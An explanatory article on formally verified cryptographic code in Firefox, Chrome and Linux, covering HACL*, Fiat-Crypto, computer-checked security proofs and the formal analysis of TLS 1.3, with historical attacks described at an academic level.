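# Machine-checked cryptographic code in Firefox, Chrome and Linux

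## What does it mean for cryptographic code to be machine-checked?

Machine-checked cryptographic code is software for encryption, signatures and key exchange that comes with a mathematical proof about its behaviour, written in a formal language so that a program can check every step. Firefox began shipping such code in 2017, and Chrome and the Linux kernel followed. Most of it comes from two research projects, HACL* (a library by Inria and Microsoft Research) and Fiat-Crypto (a code generator from MIT). The proofs cover small, heavily used routines that make up a few thousand lines in programs of many millions. For the browser code, they mainly show that it is correct, which in cryptography is a different claim from showing that it is secure.

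### One HTTPS connection

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser and the server run a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security) before any page content moves. They start by agreeing on a key. In the elliptic-curve version both sides know a public point G on a curve. The browser picks a secret number a and sends aG, meaning G added to itself a times under the curve's own addition rule. The server picks b and sends bG. The browser computes a(bG), the server computes b(aG), and these are the same point, from which both derive a key. An eavesdropper sees aG and bG, and nobody knows a feasible way to get from those to abG on an ordinary computer. (Newer connections add ML-KEM, a key exchange designed to withstand quantum computers.)

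At this point the browser shares a key with another party, which could be an impostor. The server therefore signs its part of the exchange with a long-term private key, and the browser checks the signature against the server's certificate. After that, a faster cipher such as AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305 encrypts the traffic and attaches a tag to each piece so that the receiver can detect tampering. The handshake ends with each side sending an encrypted confirmation, and the connection fails at that step if the two keys differ.

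Browsers hand all of this to a cryptographic library. Firefox uses NSS (Network Security Services), and Chrome uses BoringSSL, which Google derived from the older OpenSSL. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2019), the paper on Fiat-Crypto, reported that Android and most of Google's servers used BoringSSL too. The library performs curve operations through field arithmetic, which means adding and multiplying numbers of about 256 bits modulo a large prime. Computing aG takes a few thousand such multiplications. Processors work on 64-bit words, so the programmer spreads each number over several words, called limbs, and has to keep track of the carries between them, which cause much of the trouble.

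### Three guarantees

A proof can concern the design of a scheme, before anyone has written code for it. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) gives the usual form of such a security proof. For every attacker A who breaks the scheme with probability p_A, there is a solver B that has probability p_B of solving a problem assumed to be hard. B generally runs A as a subroutine. In the ideal case p_A ≤ p_B + ε, and B takes at most δ longer than A, with ε and δ very small. A practical attack would then give a practical solution to the hard problem, which nobody is known to have. Without a sound proof of this kind, a design can have an unnoticed flaw that makes even a flawless implementation breakable, as happened with the encryption mode AES-OCB2. *SoK*, a survey of computer-aided cryptography by Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, cites it as an ISO standard that experts believed secure until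 researchers found attacks.

Functional correctness means that a program returns what its specification prescribes on every permitted input. For C code, the proof normally includes memory safety, which means that the program never reads or writes outside the memory allocated to it. Memory safety rules out flaws like Heartbleed, the 2014 OpenSSL bug that let attackers read a server's memory over the network.

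Correct code can still leak secrets through its running time. If a routine compares a secret with a guess byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch, its running time depends on how many leading bytes of the guess are right. Secret independence, also called constant-time coding, rules out such code by requiring that branches and memory addresses not depend on secret data. Brumley and Tuveri, in *Remote Timing Attacks are Still Practical*, found a timing leak in OpenSSL's version of the Montgomery ladder, a method recommended because it performs a fixed sequence of operations. They used the leak to steal a TLS server's private key. Fixing such leaks by hand is unreliable. According to Barbosa and colleagues, a botched patch for one timing flaw in TLS led to the Lucky 13 vulnerability in OpenSSL, and the patch for Lucky 13 led to another timing flaw. Secret independence does not cover leaks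 through power consumption, electromagnetic radiation or speculative execution in the processor.

### A one-line function and its proof

Poly1305, the part of ChaCha20-Poly1305 that computes the tags, works modulo the prime 2^130 − 5. In 2017 Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *HACL∗*, specified its addition in one line, which without the type annotations reads:

    fadd e1 e2 = (e1 + e2) % prime

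This is a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the code should compute. Its integers have no size limit, and nobody would want to run it in a browser. The fast code keeps each number in three 64-bit limbs, fills only 42 or 44 bits of each, and adds limb to limb:

    a0 = a0 + b0;   a1 = a1 + b1;   a2 = a2 + b2

This code does not use the prime or handle carries. Connecting it to the specification requires a rule for reading three limbs as a number, here a0 + 2^44·a1 + 2^88·a2 modulo the prime. It also requires that the two arrays do not overlap in memory and that none of the three sums overflows 64 bits. The theorem is that, under those conditions, the number in a afterwards equals fadd of the two original numbers. The checker rejects any routine that calls this addition without a proof that the conditions hold.

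People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software that also checks them. HACL* uses F*, and Fiat-Crypto uses Rocq, formerly Coq. F* passes much of the work to an SMT solver named Z3, which decides logical and arithmetic formulas automatically. For the three-limb addition, the programmers still had to supply two lemmas before F* could complete the proof, one about the rule for reading limbs and one about how the modulo operation distributes over addition.

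The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold for the running program. Zinzindohoué and colleagues call theirs large. It includes the F* typechecker, the Z3 solver, and the tool that translates F* into C. It also includes the C compiler, unless one uses CompCert, a verified compiler that produces slower code. For Fiat-Crypto, Erbsen and colleagues list the Rocq proof assistant, the C toolchain, and a simple printer that writes out the C code.

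The specification belongs on this list as well. If someone had typed 2^130 − 3 for the prime, the team could have proved code correct that produced the wrong tags. Protzenko, Parno and colleagues (2019) describe their precautions for *EverCrypt*, a larger library that grew out of HACL*. One person translates the published standard, others review the translation against the original, and the team then runs the specification on standard test cases. It also helps that specifications are short, roughly 8,000 lines in EverCrypt against more than 40,000 lines of C and assembly. The HACL* team reduced the 25-page standard for the hash function SHA-256 to 70 lines. They also noticed that the usual test cases skip input lengths such as 55 bytes, where a padding mistake would show, so a specification that passes its tests still needs careful review.

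### What testing misses

A function that multiplies two 256-bit numbers has 2^512 possible pairs of inputs. A machine that tried a billion pairs a second would test about 2^55 of them in a year. Random tests catch ordinary mistakes because these make a large share of the answers wrong, but a missed carry may produce wrong answers only for rare inputs. If it matters only when one particular 64-bit limb is all ones, a random input triggers it once in 2^64 tries on average, which would take the same machine nearly 600 years.

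Experts can miss mistakes when they read cryptographic code. In a talk on Fiat-Crypto, Erbsen and colleagues showed an exchange about OpenSSL's multiplication for P-256, one of the two most common curves on the web. Comments in the code wrongly stated that certain sums did not overflow. A developer attached a fix, and somebody replied with a counterexample to the fix.

An older P-256 bug in OpenSSL shows how much damage such an error can do. The prime is p = 2^256 − 2^224 + 2^192 + 2^96 − 1. Its form lets the code reduce the 512-bit product to a sum S that has the same remainder modulo p and is only a few times larger than p. OpenSSL then wrote S as t + c·2^256, where t is the lower 256 bits and c is a small carry, and subtracted c·p. Since p = 2^256 − Δ, with Δ smaller than 2^224, the subtraction gives t + c·Δ. The code kept only the lower 256 bits of this result, which nearly always loses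 nothing. But if c is positive and t is very close to 2^256, the result needs a 257th bit, which the code drops, so the answer is wrong. A negative c can cause a similar error when t is close to 0.

In 2007 a user reported on the OpenSSL mailing list that the library was producing wrong answers, and version 0.9.8h fixed the bug. In late 2011 *Practical realisation and elimination of an ECC-related software bug attack*, by Brumley, Barbosa and colleagues, showed that attackers could use the bug to recover private keys. They put the chance of an error on random inputs below 10·2^−29, or about one in 54 million, too rare for OpenSSL's random tests to catch. But they also found a pattern of inputs, with some bits fixed and the rest free, that should trigger the error every time, so an attacker would not have to rely on chance.

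The attack works on a server that reuses its secret number b. Some configurations reused it by design, and OpenSSL did so by default even in the mode meant to use fresh numbers, unless the application opted out. The server multiplies b by whatever point the client sends, processing b one digit at a time, starting from the leading digit. The attacker, who already knows the leading digits, guesses the next one and searches offline, through roughly 100 million candidates, for a point that triggers the error only if the guess is right. They then send that point and try to complete the handshake. If the handshake fails, the two sides have computed different keys, so the guess was right. Recovering the whole key took 633 handshakes on average. An attacker who recovered a certificate's long-term key could impersonate the server and decrypt past sessions.

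According to Brumley's public notice, *CVE-2011-4354* (2011), the flaw affected only 32-bit builds. But Ubuntu 9.10 shipped the vulnerable version more than a year after the fix existed.

Brumley and colleagues also tried to prove the faulty method correct. They rewrote it in a small language built for verification, but could not complete the proof because it required showing that S − c·p stays below 2^256, the false assumption behind the bug. They class the bug as a design error because the programmer had correctly implemented a wrong method, so comparing the code with that method would not have revealed it. Their experiment covered a model of the reduction step, simplified to positive sums, not OpenSSL's C code. *Verifying ECC Implementations*, from the formal-methods company Galois, describes a proof about real code. Galois wrote a fast Java implementation of elliptic-curve signatures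 in 2011, set out to prove it equivalent to a reference specification, and found a very similar bug in its own code.

### How common were such bugs?

Zinzindohoué and colleagues counted 11 OpenSSL security advisories for core cryptographic routines between the start of 2016 and their 2017 paper. Six were memory errors, three were timing leaks and two were mistakes in big-number arithmetic. Protzenko and colleagues counted 24 vulnerabilities in libcrypto, OpenSSL's cryptographic library, from January 2016 to May 2019. Eleven were failures of functional correctness, including three carry bugs, eight were side-channel leaks, four were memory errors and one was a misconfiguration. The two totals can't be added because the periods overlap. The categories also differ, since the later list counts a buffer overflow and a missing bounds check as failures of functional correctness.

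The EverCrypt team estimated that its own methods would have prevented 23 of the 24 vulnerabilities, including some in algorithms it had not implemented. The exception was a feature that loaded primes from a file without checking that they were safe. OpenSSL rated 14 of the 24 as low severity and five as high. The count shows that a widely used and closely watched library kept producing the kinds of error that proofs rule out, but not that it was leaking keys every few weeks.

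### What the browser code carries

The verified routines in NSS and BoringSSL come with proofs of functional correctness, while secret independence holds in varying degree. In HACL*, the programmer marks values as secret, and F* rejects code that branches on them or uses them as array indices. Fiat-Crypto produces code without branches, built from operations that take the same time on any input with many common compilers and processors. Erbsen and colleagues conclude that the code is free of timing leaks where that condition holds. Both arguments cover only the C source. Barthe notes that ordinary compilers are known to insert branches that break the constant-time property, so the machine code in a browser may have weaker timing protection than the C it came from.

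Security proofs linked to the code are rare. The HACL* paper leaves cryptographic security out, and the EverCrypt paper lists it as future work. Field arithmetic alone hardly needs such a proof, since multiplication modulo a prime has no security property to prove until it is part of a scheme. Barbosa and colleagues reviewed the verified implementations published from 2014 to 2019 and credited HACL* and its relatives with partial security proofs, which covered only authenticated encryption and were done partly by hand. They found just one implementation, of the hash standard SHA-3, that was fast and had linked, machine-checked proofs of security, correctness and side-channel resistance.

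## Why were paper security proofs not enough, and how did computers come to check them?

Cryptographers wrote security proofs on paper for about twenty years before anyone built tools to check them. Unlike a mistake in a program, which may cause a crash or a failed test, a mistake in a proof stays hidden until someone reads the proof closely. Some of the field's best-known proofs contained errors that went unnoticed for years, and by 2005 leading cryptographers were writing that nobody could check all the new proofs.

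### Security as a game

Nobody can prove that an encryption scheme is secure without first defining security carefully. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message. If a scheme always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper who expects either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words and see which ciphertext matches, even if nobody could ever decrypt the message without the private key. In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed encryption that mixes fresh random bits into every ciphertext. They also gave a definition of security which requires that no attacker with realistic computing power can tell an encryption of "yes" from an encryption of "no".

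Cryptographers now usually state this definition as a game between a challenger and an attacker. Barthe, in *Computer-aided cryptographic proofs*, writes the game as a short program, roughly like this:

    (sk, pk) = K()              the challenger makes a key pair
    (m0, m1) = A1(pk)           the attacker picks two messages
    b = random bit
    c = E(pk, m_b)              the challenger encrypts one of them
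    b' = A2(c)                  the attacker guesses which
    the attacker wins if b' = b

An attacker who guesses at random wins half the time, so the scheme is secure if no feasible attacker wins with a probability far from 1/2. Many applications need protection against a stronger attacker, who can also ask the challenger to decrypt any ciphertext except c. This is called a chosen-ciphertext attack, and real servers sometimes make one possible by accident. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt RSA ciphertexts by sending a server altered versions and watching which ones it rejected as badly formatted.

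The hard problem that a proof relies on is also a game. For RSA, the challenger picks a random y and publishes f(y), where f is the RSA function, and the solver wins by finding y. A security proof builds such a solver, called a reduction, that uses the encryption attacker. The reduction must convincingly play the challenger to that attacker, which is difficult because, for example, it has to answer decryption requests without the private key.

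### Seventeen years of proofs for one padding scheme

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP (Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding) in 1994 as a safe way to encrypt with RSA. RSA by itself is a trapdoor permutation, which means that anyone can compute f but only the holder of the private key can invert it. It is also deterministic, so it loses the game above. OAEP therefore scrambles the message m with a random string r before applying f:

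    s = G(r) xor (m followed by k1 zeros)
    t = H(s) xor r
    c = f(s followed by t)

The proof treats the hash functions G and H as random oracles, which are tables of random values that anyone can read, but only one entry at a time. The receiver inverts f, computes r = t xor H(s), unmasks s with G(r), and rejects the ciphertext unless the k1 zeros appear.

Bellare and Rogaway argued that decryption requests cannot help an attacker. Barring a lucky guess, with probability about 2^−k1, the attacker must ask for H(s) and G(r) to make a ciphertext that passes the zero check. The reduction has a record of those queries, so it can use them to recover the message and answer without the private key. The 1994 proof covers attackers who build ciphertexts from scratch, but not those who try to alter the challenge ciphertext c after receiving it, because the challenger made the queries behind c.

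In 2001 Victor Shoup published an example that shows how serious the gap is. Imagine a permutation that leaves s readable and hides only t, so that f(s, t) = (s, g(t)). It is hard to invert if g is. Suppose also that anyone can turn g(t) into g(t xor e) for an e of their choice, without learning t. The attacker receives c = (s, g(t)), an encryption of m, picks any nonzero d as long as the message, and sets

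    s' = s xor (d followed by k1 zeros)
    t' = t xor H(s) xor H(s')

The attacker cannot compute t', but can turn g(t) into g(t') because they can obtain both H(s) and H(s'). They then request the decryption of (s', g(t')). The receiver computes t' xor H(s') = t xor H(s) = r, the original random string. Unmasking s' with G(r) gives m xor d followed by k1 zeros, so the check passes and the receiver returns m xor d. The attacker knows d, so they learn m from a single request.

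Shoup's permutation was a theoretical construction, and RSA does not leave s readable, so the example broke no deployed system. The 1994 proof assumed only that f is hard to invert, and the example means that no standard reduction can prove OAEP secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks from that assumption alone.

Shoup proposed a modified scheme with a valid proof. In the same year, Fujisaki, Okamoto, Pointcheval and Stern proved the original OAEP secure under a stronger assumption, that it is hard to find just the s part of the input from f(s followed by t). For RSA, finding s is about as hard as finding the whole input, provided that s makes up more than half of it. Multiplying an RSA ciphertext by the encryption of a known number multiplies the hidden input by that number. Someone who could find the leading part of any input could therefore do so for two related inputs and use the results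 to recover the whole input. So users of RSA with OAEP did not have to change anything.

Even then the argument was not finished. In Barthe's account, Pointcheval filled gaps in the 2001 proof in 2004, and Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz found in 2009 that the security definition itself needed clarifying. In 2011 Barthe, Grégoire, Lakhnech and Zanella-Béguelin completed a machine-checked proof, which also filled gaps in the 2004 version. It bounds the attacker's distance from 1/2 by

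    Pr[solver finds s] + (3·qD·qG + qD² + 4·qD + qG) / 2^k0 + 2·qD / 2^k1

where qD counts decryption requests, qG counts questions to G, and k0 is the length of r. The solver may output a list of candidates and wins if s is among them.

Suppose an attacker makes 2^30 decryption requests and 2^60 queries each to G and H, with a 160-bit r. The term with k0 is then below 2^−68, which is excellent. But the theorem bounds the solver's running time by the attacker's own time plus qD·qG·qH evaluations of f, which here is 2^150 evaluations. Breaking a 2048-bit RSA key directly is usually estimated to take around 2^112 operations, so the existence of such a slow solver would be consistent with RSA being secure. The proof is correct, but with these numbers it gives no concrete guarantee for a 2048-bit key. Checking a proof by computer can confirm that the bound follows from the assumptions, but people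 still have to judge whether the bound is useful.

### The case for letting a computer check

OAEP was unusual mainly in how many people examined it. Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues opened their talk on *Computer-aided security proofs for the working cryptographer* (2011) with two earlier complaints. Shai Halevi wrote in 2005 that "We generate more proofs than we carefully verify", and that some published proofs were incorrect as a result. Bellare and Rogaway thought that "many proofs in cryptography have become essentially unverifiable".

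Halevi called for software to take over the mundane part of a proof, which is mostly checking that two pieces of code give the same probability distribution on the variables they share. People would still do the creative part, which is finding the reduction and the main steps. In a related point about standards bodies, Barbosa and colleagues argue that a plausible claim with a proof that nobody can audit deserves no more trust than the claim alone, and may be worse because it creates a false sense of security.

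A program could do the mundane part only if proofs had a regular form. Bellare and Rogaway, and separately Shoup, had written tutorials on such a form, now known as game hopping. The cryptographer starts with the game that defines security and changes its code a little at a time until the attacker's probability of winning is obvious. For each change, the cryptographer bounds how much that probability can move, then adds up the bounds to get the final result.

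A common hop concerns block ciphers such as AES. For each key, AES is a permutation of 128-bit blocks, so two different inputs never have the same output. A typical proof begins by replacing AES under a secret key with a uniformly random permutation, at the cost of whatever chance the attacker has of telling the two apart. Random permutations are awkward to calculate with, because each output depends on the earlier ones. The next hop therefore replaces the permutation with a random function, which picks every output independently. In code, the permutation answers a new question x like this:

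    y = random n-bit value
    if y was an earlier output:
        bad = true
        y = random value among those not yet used
    remember and return y

Deleting the line that picks y again gives the random function. The two programs behave identically until bad becomes true, so the attacker's winning probability differs between them by at most the probability that bad becomes true. With q questions there are q(q−1)/2 pairs of outputs, and two independent n-bit outputs coincide with probability 2^−n, so the hop changes the attacker's winning probability by at most q(q−1)/2^(n+1).

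For n = 128 and q = 2^40 (about 18 terabytes of data), the bound is roughly 2^80/2^129 = 2^−49, or one in 560 trillion. Older ciphers such as Triple DES have 64-bit blocks, so after only 2^32 blocks, or 34 gigabytes, the bound is about 1/2, which is too weak to be useful.

Even this lemma had a widely circulated proof that was wrong, as Bellare and Rogaway pointed out, and a great many people had read it without objecting. The proof relied on the claim that a random function looks exactly like a random permutation if no two outputs coincide. That fails when the attacker uses the answers to decide how many questions to ask. Suppose blocks are one bit long, and the attacker asks for the output at 0, then asks for the output at 1 only if the first output was 1. With a permutation, the first output is 0 in half of all runs. With a function, a quarter of runs repeat an output, always after a first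 output of 1, so the first output is 0 in two-thirds of the remaining runs. The lemma is still true, and the argument with the bad flag proves it, because that argument never considers the runs without a repeat in isolation.

### CryptoVerif searches for the games

*A Computationally Sound Mechanized Prover for Security Protocols* (Blanchet, 2005) presented the tool that became CryptoVerif. Automatic protocol checkers already existed, but they treated encryption as a perfect black box. Researchers still wrote proofs by hand under the more realistic assumptions that messages are strings of bits and attackers are probabilistic algorithms. Blanchet (2009) later described the aim as automating these proofs.

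A CryptoVerif user describes the protocol as a set of communicating processes and states what should stay secret or authentic. Each cryptographic assumption is written as a pair of programs that a feasible attacker has only a small chance of telling apart, with a formula for that chance. For encryption, one program encrypts the real message and the other encrypts a string of zeros of the same length. CryptoVerif looks for code that matches one program in the current version of the protocol, called a game, and tries rewriting code that almost matches. It checks that the key does not appear anywhere else, then substitutes the other program and adds the formula to a running total. It then simplifies the game, for instance by removing a branch that the attacker could reach only by guessing a random number. The search succeeds when the secret no longer affects anything the attacker sees.

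CryptoVerif's proof search can handle a standard key exchange with little or no help. For larger protocols, the user has to tell the tool which transformation to try next. A failed search may mean that the protocol is open to attack, or only that the tool needs another hint. CryptoVerif does not produce an attack trace when a search fails (Bhargavan, 2025, *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*).

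### EasyCrypt checks relations between programs

CertiCrypt, which Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin developed inside Rocq, kept more closely to Halevi's division of labour. The user writes all the games, and the tool checks the argument that connects each game to the next. EasyCrypt followed in 2011 with its own language and much more automation.

Both rest on a logic for statements about two programs at once. A simple encryption scheme that Bellare and Rogaway proposed in 1993 shows how it works. To encrypt m, one picks a random r and sends f(r) together with H(r) xor m. Barthe's proof uses three versions of the encryption step:

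    Real:         h = H(r);       s = h xor m;   send f(r), s
    RandomPad:    h = random;     s = h xor m;   send f(r), s
    RandomText:   s = random;     h = s xor m;   send f(r), s

Let L be the list of questions the attacker has asked H. The statement connecting Real and RandomPad, lightly rewritten, is

    { true }  Real ~ RandomPad  { if r is not in L in RandomPad, then b and b' agree }

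The part before the programs is what must hold at the start, here nothing in particular. The part after them is what holds at the end. The whole statement means that the random choices of the two programs can be paired up so that, unless the attacker asked for H(r) in RandomPad, both runs end with the same challenge bit b and the same guess b'. This works because H(r) is itself a fresh random value as long as nobody has asked for it. The tool then derives that the attacker's chance of winning differs between Real and RandomPad by at most the probability that r is in L in RandomPad.

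RandomPad and RandomText are always equivalent, because h and h xor m are equally random. In RandomText nothing the attacker receives depends on b, so they win exactly half the time. The proof then bounds the chance that they ask H about r by using the attacker to build a solver for f. Given a value x, the solver gives the attacker x and a random string as the ciphertext, waits for the guess, and searches the attacker's questions to H for a z with f(z) = x. The attacker's chance of winning therefore differs from 1/2 by at most the solver's chance of inverting f.

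The EasyCrypt user must supply the three programs, the solver, and a statement for each hop. Most statements also need invariants, which are facts that stay true whatever the attacker does, such as that the two tables for H agree everywhere except at r. For the hop to RandomText, the user tells EasyCrypt to pair each random choice h with h xor m. EasyCrypt then works through the programs instruction by instruction and passes the remaining logical formulas to SMT solvers. Finally, the user combines the bounds and checks the running time of the solver they supplied. The process follows a careful paper proof quite closely, and Barbosa and colleagues consider EasyCrypt the closest of the tools to what cryptographers write by hand.

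CryptoVerif takes less effort to use and suits protocols with many cases. Its users have applied it to TLS 1.3, the messenger Signal and the VPN protocol WireGuard. EasyCrypt can express more kinds of argument, and its users have applied it to the hash standard SHA-3 and Amazon's key management system. Other tools find proofs automatically in narrow areas. ZooCrypt does this for padding-based public-key encryption schemes such as OAEP.

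The tools differ in what their users have to trust. CertiCrypt users have to trust Rocq, whose core many other projects also depend on. CryptoVerif users have to trust the whole tool, since nothing else checks the games it produces. EasyCrypt users have to trust its implementation of the logic and the SMT solvers. A bug in any of these could let a false proof through, but it would do harm only if it coincided with a user's mistake.

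SSProve, a more recent tool, returned to the earlier approach of working inside Rocq. It represents games as packages of code that users can link together and swap. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) added a new rule to SSProve for comparing two probabilistic programs, and proved in Rocq that the rule gives only valid conclusions. Adding such a rule to a standalone tool would normally mean more code to trust. The paper used the rule to check a security reduction for homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data.

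### The proofs are still hard to write

Dupressoir, Hülsing and colleagues (2025), in *How Hard Can It Be to Formalize a Proof?*, tried to find out where the effort of formalizing a proof goes. They chose CryptoBox, which lets a sender and a receiver with public keys exchange encrypted and authenticated messages. Each side derives a shared key from its own private key and the other's public key, then uses an ordinary symmetric cipher. The main steps of the natural paper proof are to replace the shared keys with random ones and then appeal to the security of the cipher.

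They formalized the result in EasyCrypt three times. The first version follows Bellare and Rogaway's style, in which each game is a single program. The second uses state-separating proofs, which divide a game into packages that each keep their own variables, so that one package can be replaced without revisiting the others. The third blends the two styles and was meant to avoid the difficulties they expected. The style of the definitions changed how complicated the proof became, and they argue that the same would hold for a detailed proof on paper. The best choice of style depended on what the proof writer wanted. They are among EasyCrypt's most experienced users, and fourteen years after its release they still describe machine-checked proofs as prohibitively complex in many interesting cases.

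Interactive protocols are harder to verify. *Principles for pRHL Proofs of Cryptographic Protocols* (Barbosa, Dupressoir and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple key agreement protocol as its test case. The team completed an exploratory proof, failed at a more structured one, and then found a version they regard as close to essential. They attribute the difficulty to combining two kinds of invariant. The cryptographic steps rely on invariants that describe what the variables contain at a given moment, while the protocol's structure requires invariants that describe the order in which things happened. EasyCrypt handles encryption schemes and signatures well because their proofs mostly involve only the first kind.

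Checking a proof by machine is worthwhile even when it is difficult, because the hard spots are often where paper proofs go wrong. Dupressoir has described work on the privacy of Helios, an electronic voting system. Two published proofs for similar systems both had minor issues and a significant gap. Both proofs relied on a theory of zero-knowledge proofs, in which someone proves a statement without revealing why it is true. The theory did not apply to statements that involve a random oracle, as those in the voting system did, and nobody had raised the problem.

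### TLS 1.3: checking a design before publication

TLS is far larger than any of these examples, and for most of its history nobody proved much about a new version before its release. Researchers found attacks, browser makers patched them, and the next version of the standard included a more lasting fix. When the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) began work on TLS 1.3 in 2014, it invited researchers to analyse the drafts. According to Cryspen (2023), a company that builds verified cryptographic software, the work on TLS 1.3 took four years, 28 drafts and 12 IETF meetings.

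Much of the checking used symbolic tools, mainly ProVerif and Tamarin. They treat a message as an expression such as enc(m, k), which the attacker can decrypt only with the key k. In this model, the attacker cannot guess part of a key or exploit a statistical weakness. This leaves out real dangers, but it lets the tools search an unlimited number of parallel sessions for ways to misuse the protocol. When they find an attack, they return its steps.

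Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi (2017), in *Verified Models and Reference Implementations for the TLS 1.3 Standard Candidate*, used both approaches on draft 18. They first wrote a 400-line ProVerif library that deliberately modelled the cryptography as fallible. For instance, if a server chose a weak group for key exchange, the attacker knew every resulting key. As a warm-up, they modelled TLS 1.2 in about 200 lines and checked whether an attacker could learn a message. ProVerif found that an attacker could if the server's private key had leaked. They added that case as an exception and ran the check again, and ProVerif found another attack, through weak key-exchange groups. They kept adding exceptions until it found no more attacks. Most of the effort went into working out the right queries, and the final one had six exceptions, each matching a known attack on badly configured servers.

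One flaw they found in TLS 1.3 involved early data, which a returning client sends in its first message to save time. The client encrypts this data with a key it shares with the server from an earlier connection. Up to draft 12, it could also sign the data with a certificate to prove its identity. Suppose a client C shares a key with a malicious server M, and M shares a different key with an honest server S. C sends M signed early data. M decrypts it, encrypts it again under the key it shares with S, and forwards it. S sees a valid signature from C and acts on the request, which C never meant for S. If M is a website that controls what C's browser sends, it could, for example, change C's account settings at S. Draft 13 removed the option to sign early data.

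They had reported a related attack earlier, which led to a fix in draft 7. The same weakness was in QUIC, Google's fast transport protocol, and in OPTLS, the research design that TLS 1.3 borrowed from. Several published analyses of those protocols had missed it because they did not consider clients that authenticate themselves, and so never stated the property that the attack violates. Checking those proofs by machine would not have caught the weakness either, because a proof checker only checks properties that someone has written down.

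Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin to analyse draft 10 of TLS 1.3 and found that an attacker might impersonate a client when it resumed an earlier session. Draft 11 fixed this flaw. They later found behaviour in draft 21 that undermined some strong authentication guarantees. Other researchers found that an attacker could force connections using draft 12 down to an older TLS version, and draft 13 added a countermeasure. Bhargavan and colleagues used ProVerif to confirm that the countermeasure stops the attack.

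The computing times were manageable. ProVerif needed a few seconds for TLS 1.2 or TLS 1.3 alone, several minutes for the two together, and hours on a powerful workstation for a model with all modes. Barbosa and colleagues report about an hour for ProVerif on TLS 1.3, and about a week with 100 gigabytes of memory for Tamarin. They warn against comparing the tools by running time, since the models differ. Being able to edit a model and run it again mattered more, because the standard changed every few weeks. Paper proofs for drafts 5, 9 and 10 were out of date by draft 18.

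For the stronger kind of guarantee, Bhargavan and colleagues used CryptoVerif to produce the first machine-checked cryptographic proof for TLS 1.3. The proof reduces the security of draft 18 to standard assumptions about the key exchange, signatures, hashes and encryption. They also used ProVerif to show that the guarantees depend on server configuration. TLS 1.3 dropped an old RSA mode that is open to Bleichenbacher's attack, but if a server still offers that mode in TLS 1.2 under the same certificate, an attacker can forge signatures for TLS 1.3 connections.

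These analyses changed TLS 1.3 itself, so they affected every browser that supports it. Such analysis has continued since TLS 1.3 was published. The protocol still sends the website's name unencrypted in its first message, and an extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides it. Several early proposals for the extension were broken. According to Bhargavan's 2025 talk, researchers have since used ProVerif to prove that the extension protects the name and preserves the security of TLS 1.3.

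### Why the handshake code has no such proof

The browsers' handshake code, in NSS and BoringSSL, is supposed to follow the design, but it is hand-written C and C++, and no proof connects it to the models in ProVerif or CryptoVerif. It has to parse untrusted messages, track the state of each connection, support old versions, and call the cryptographic routines in the right order. Some of the worst TLS bugs were in code like this. In one family of bugs, libraries accepted handshakes with missing or out-of-order messages.

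The first serious attempt at a proof for such code was miTLS, by researchers at Microsoft and Inria. It implemented TLS up to version 1.2 in F#, a functional programming language, with computer-checked proofs that the code itself was cryptographically secure. The researchers also found attacks on the standard, including the Triple Handshake attack, in which a malicious server impersonates a client by linking three handshakes. But they intended miTLS as a reference implementation, not for deployment.

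Project Everest, a collaboration that Microsoft Research started in 2016 with Inria and later Carnegie Mellon University, set out to build a version that browsers and servers could use. It would support TLS 1.3, compile to C, and carry proofs of both correctness and security. Project Everest (2025), the team's retrospective, reports that the team finished the record layer, which encrypts the data once both sides have a key, with a full proof and good performance. The handshake code was complete and worked with other implementations, but its proof was unfinished. To prove the handshake secure, the team developed the method of state-separating proofs and wrote a detailed security proof on paper, but it never managed to carry that proof over to the code. It attributes this to several factors, including the shifting priorities of a large team. Early versions of Microsoft's QUIC implementation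 for Windows used the handshake code despite the missing proof.

Verifying the code that browsers already have would be harder still. Bhargavan estimates that each verified TLS component has taken many student-years, and that 90% of the time spent verifying C and assembly goes into proving memory safety. He thinks this is too much work to extend to all of OpenSSL. Handshakes are harder to verify than cryptographic routines because they are longer and lack a compact mathematical specification, and because their security also depends on what an attacker does between messages.

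Rust, a newer systems language, removes part of the burden because its compiler rules out most memory errors. Cryspen used it to write Bertie, a small implementation of TLS 1.3, and built a tool, hax, that translates Rust code into the languages of several provers. Kiefer and Schneider-Bensch (2024) describe the first results in *Cryptographic protocol verification with hax*. The tool turned about 900 lines of handshake code into about 4,500 lines of ProVerif, and they added some 500 lines by hand to define the overall set-up and the security properties to check. ProVerif then proved that a client that completes a handshake is talking to the intended server, unless the server's private key or an earlier shared key has leaked. It also proved that the attacker never learns the session key. The model left out the encoding of messages and the encryption of records.

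Bhargavan, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Security and Functional Verification of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations in Rust*, extended this to a post-quantum version, which they call the first verified library of its kind. They used F* to prove that the parsers are correct and that the code cannot crash, ProVerif to prove the protocol's security, and SSProve to give a cryptographic proof of the key schedule, which derives all the keys. The result comes close to what Everest had planned for the handshake, but the ProVerif proof still assumes that encryption is perfect, and the more realistic SSProve proof covers only the key schedule.

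AI agents have since written a TLS 1.3 client and server with proofs of functional correctness, which Everest's handshake lacked, but no proof of any cryptographic security property. *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server*, a chapter of F*'s online documentation, describes how agents running GPT-5.5 wrote both programs in about two weeks. The programs support one common set of algorithms, without early data or session resumption, and reuse verified routines from HACL*. F* checked that more than 130,000 lines of implementation and proof follow a specification of a few thousand lines, which the agents also wrote. To test the specification, the agents proved that a client and server that have seen the same handshake messages derive the same keys. The human authors also ran both programs successfully against OpenSSL, but they do not consider the code ready for production.

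## How does HACL* prove that a fast C program computes the right function?

Single cryptographic routines are much easier to verify than handshakes, and by 2016 researchers had proofs for several real ones. Some covered only part of a routine, some required thousands of lines written by hand, and some applied to code far too slow for a browser. HACL* was an attempt to verify a whole set of modern routines and match the speed of good C code.

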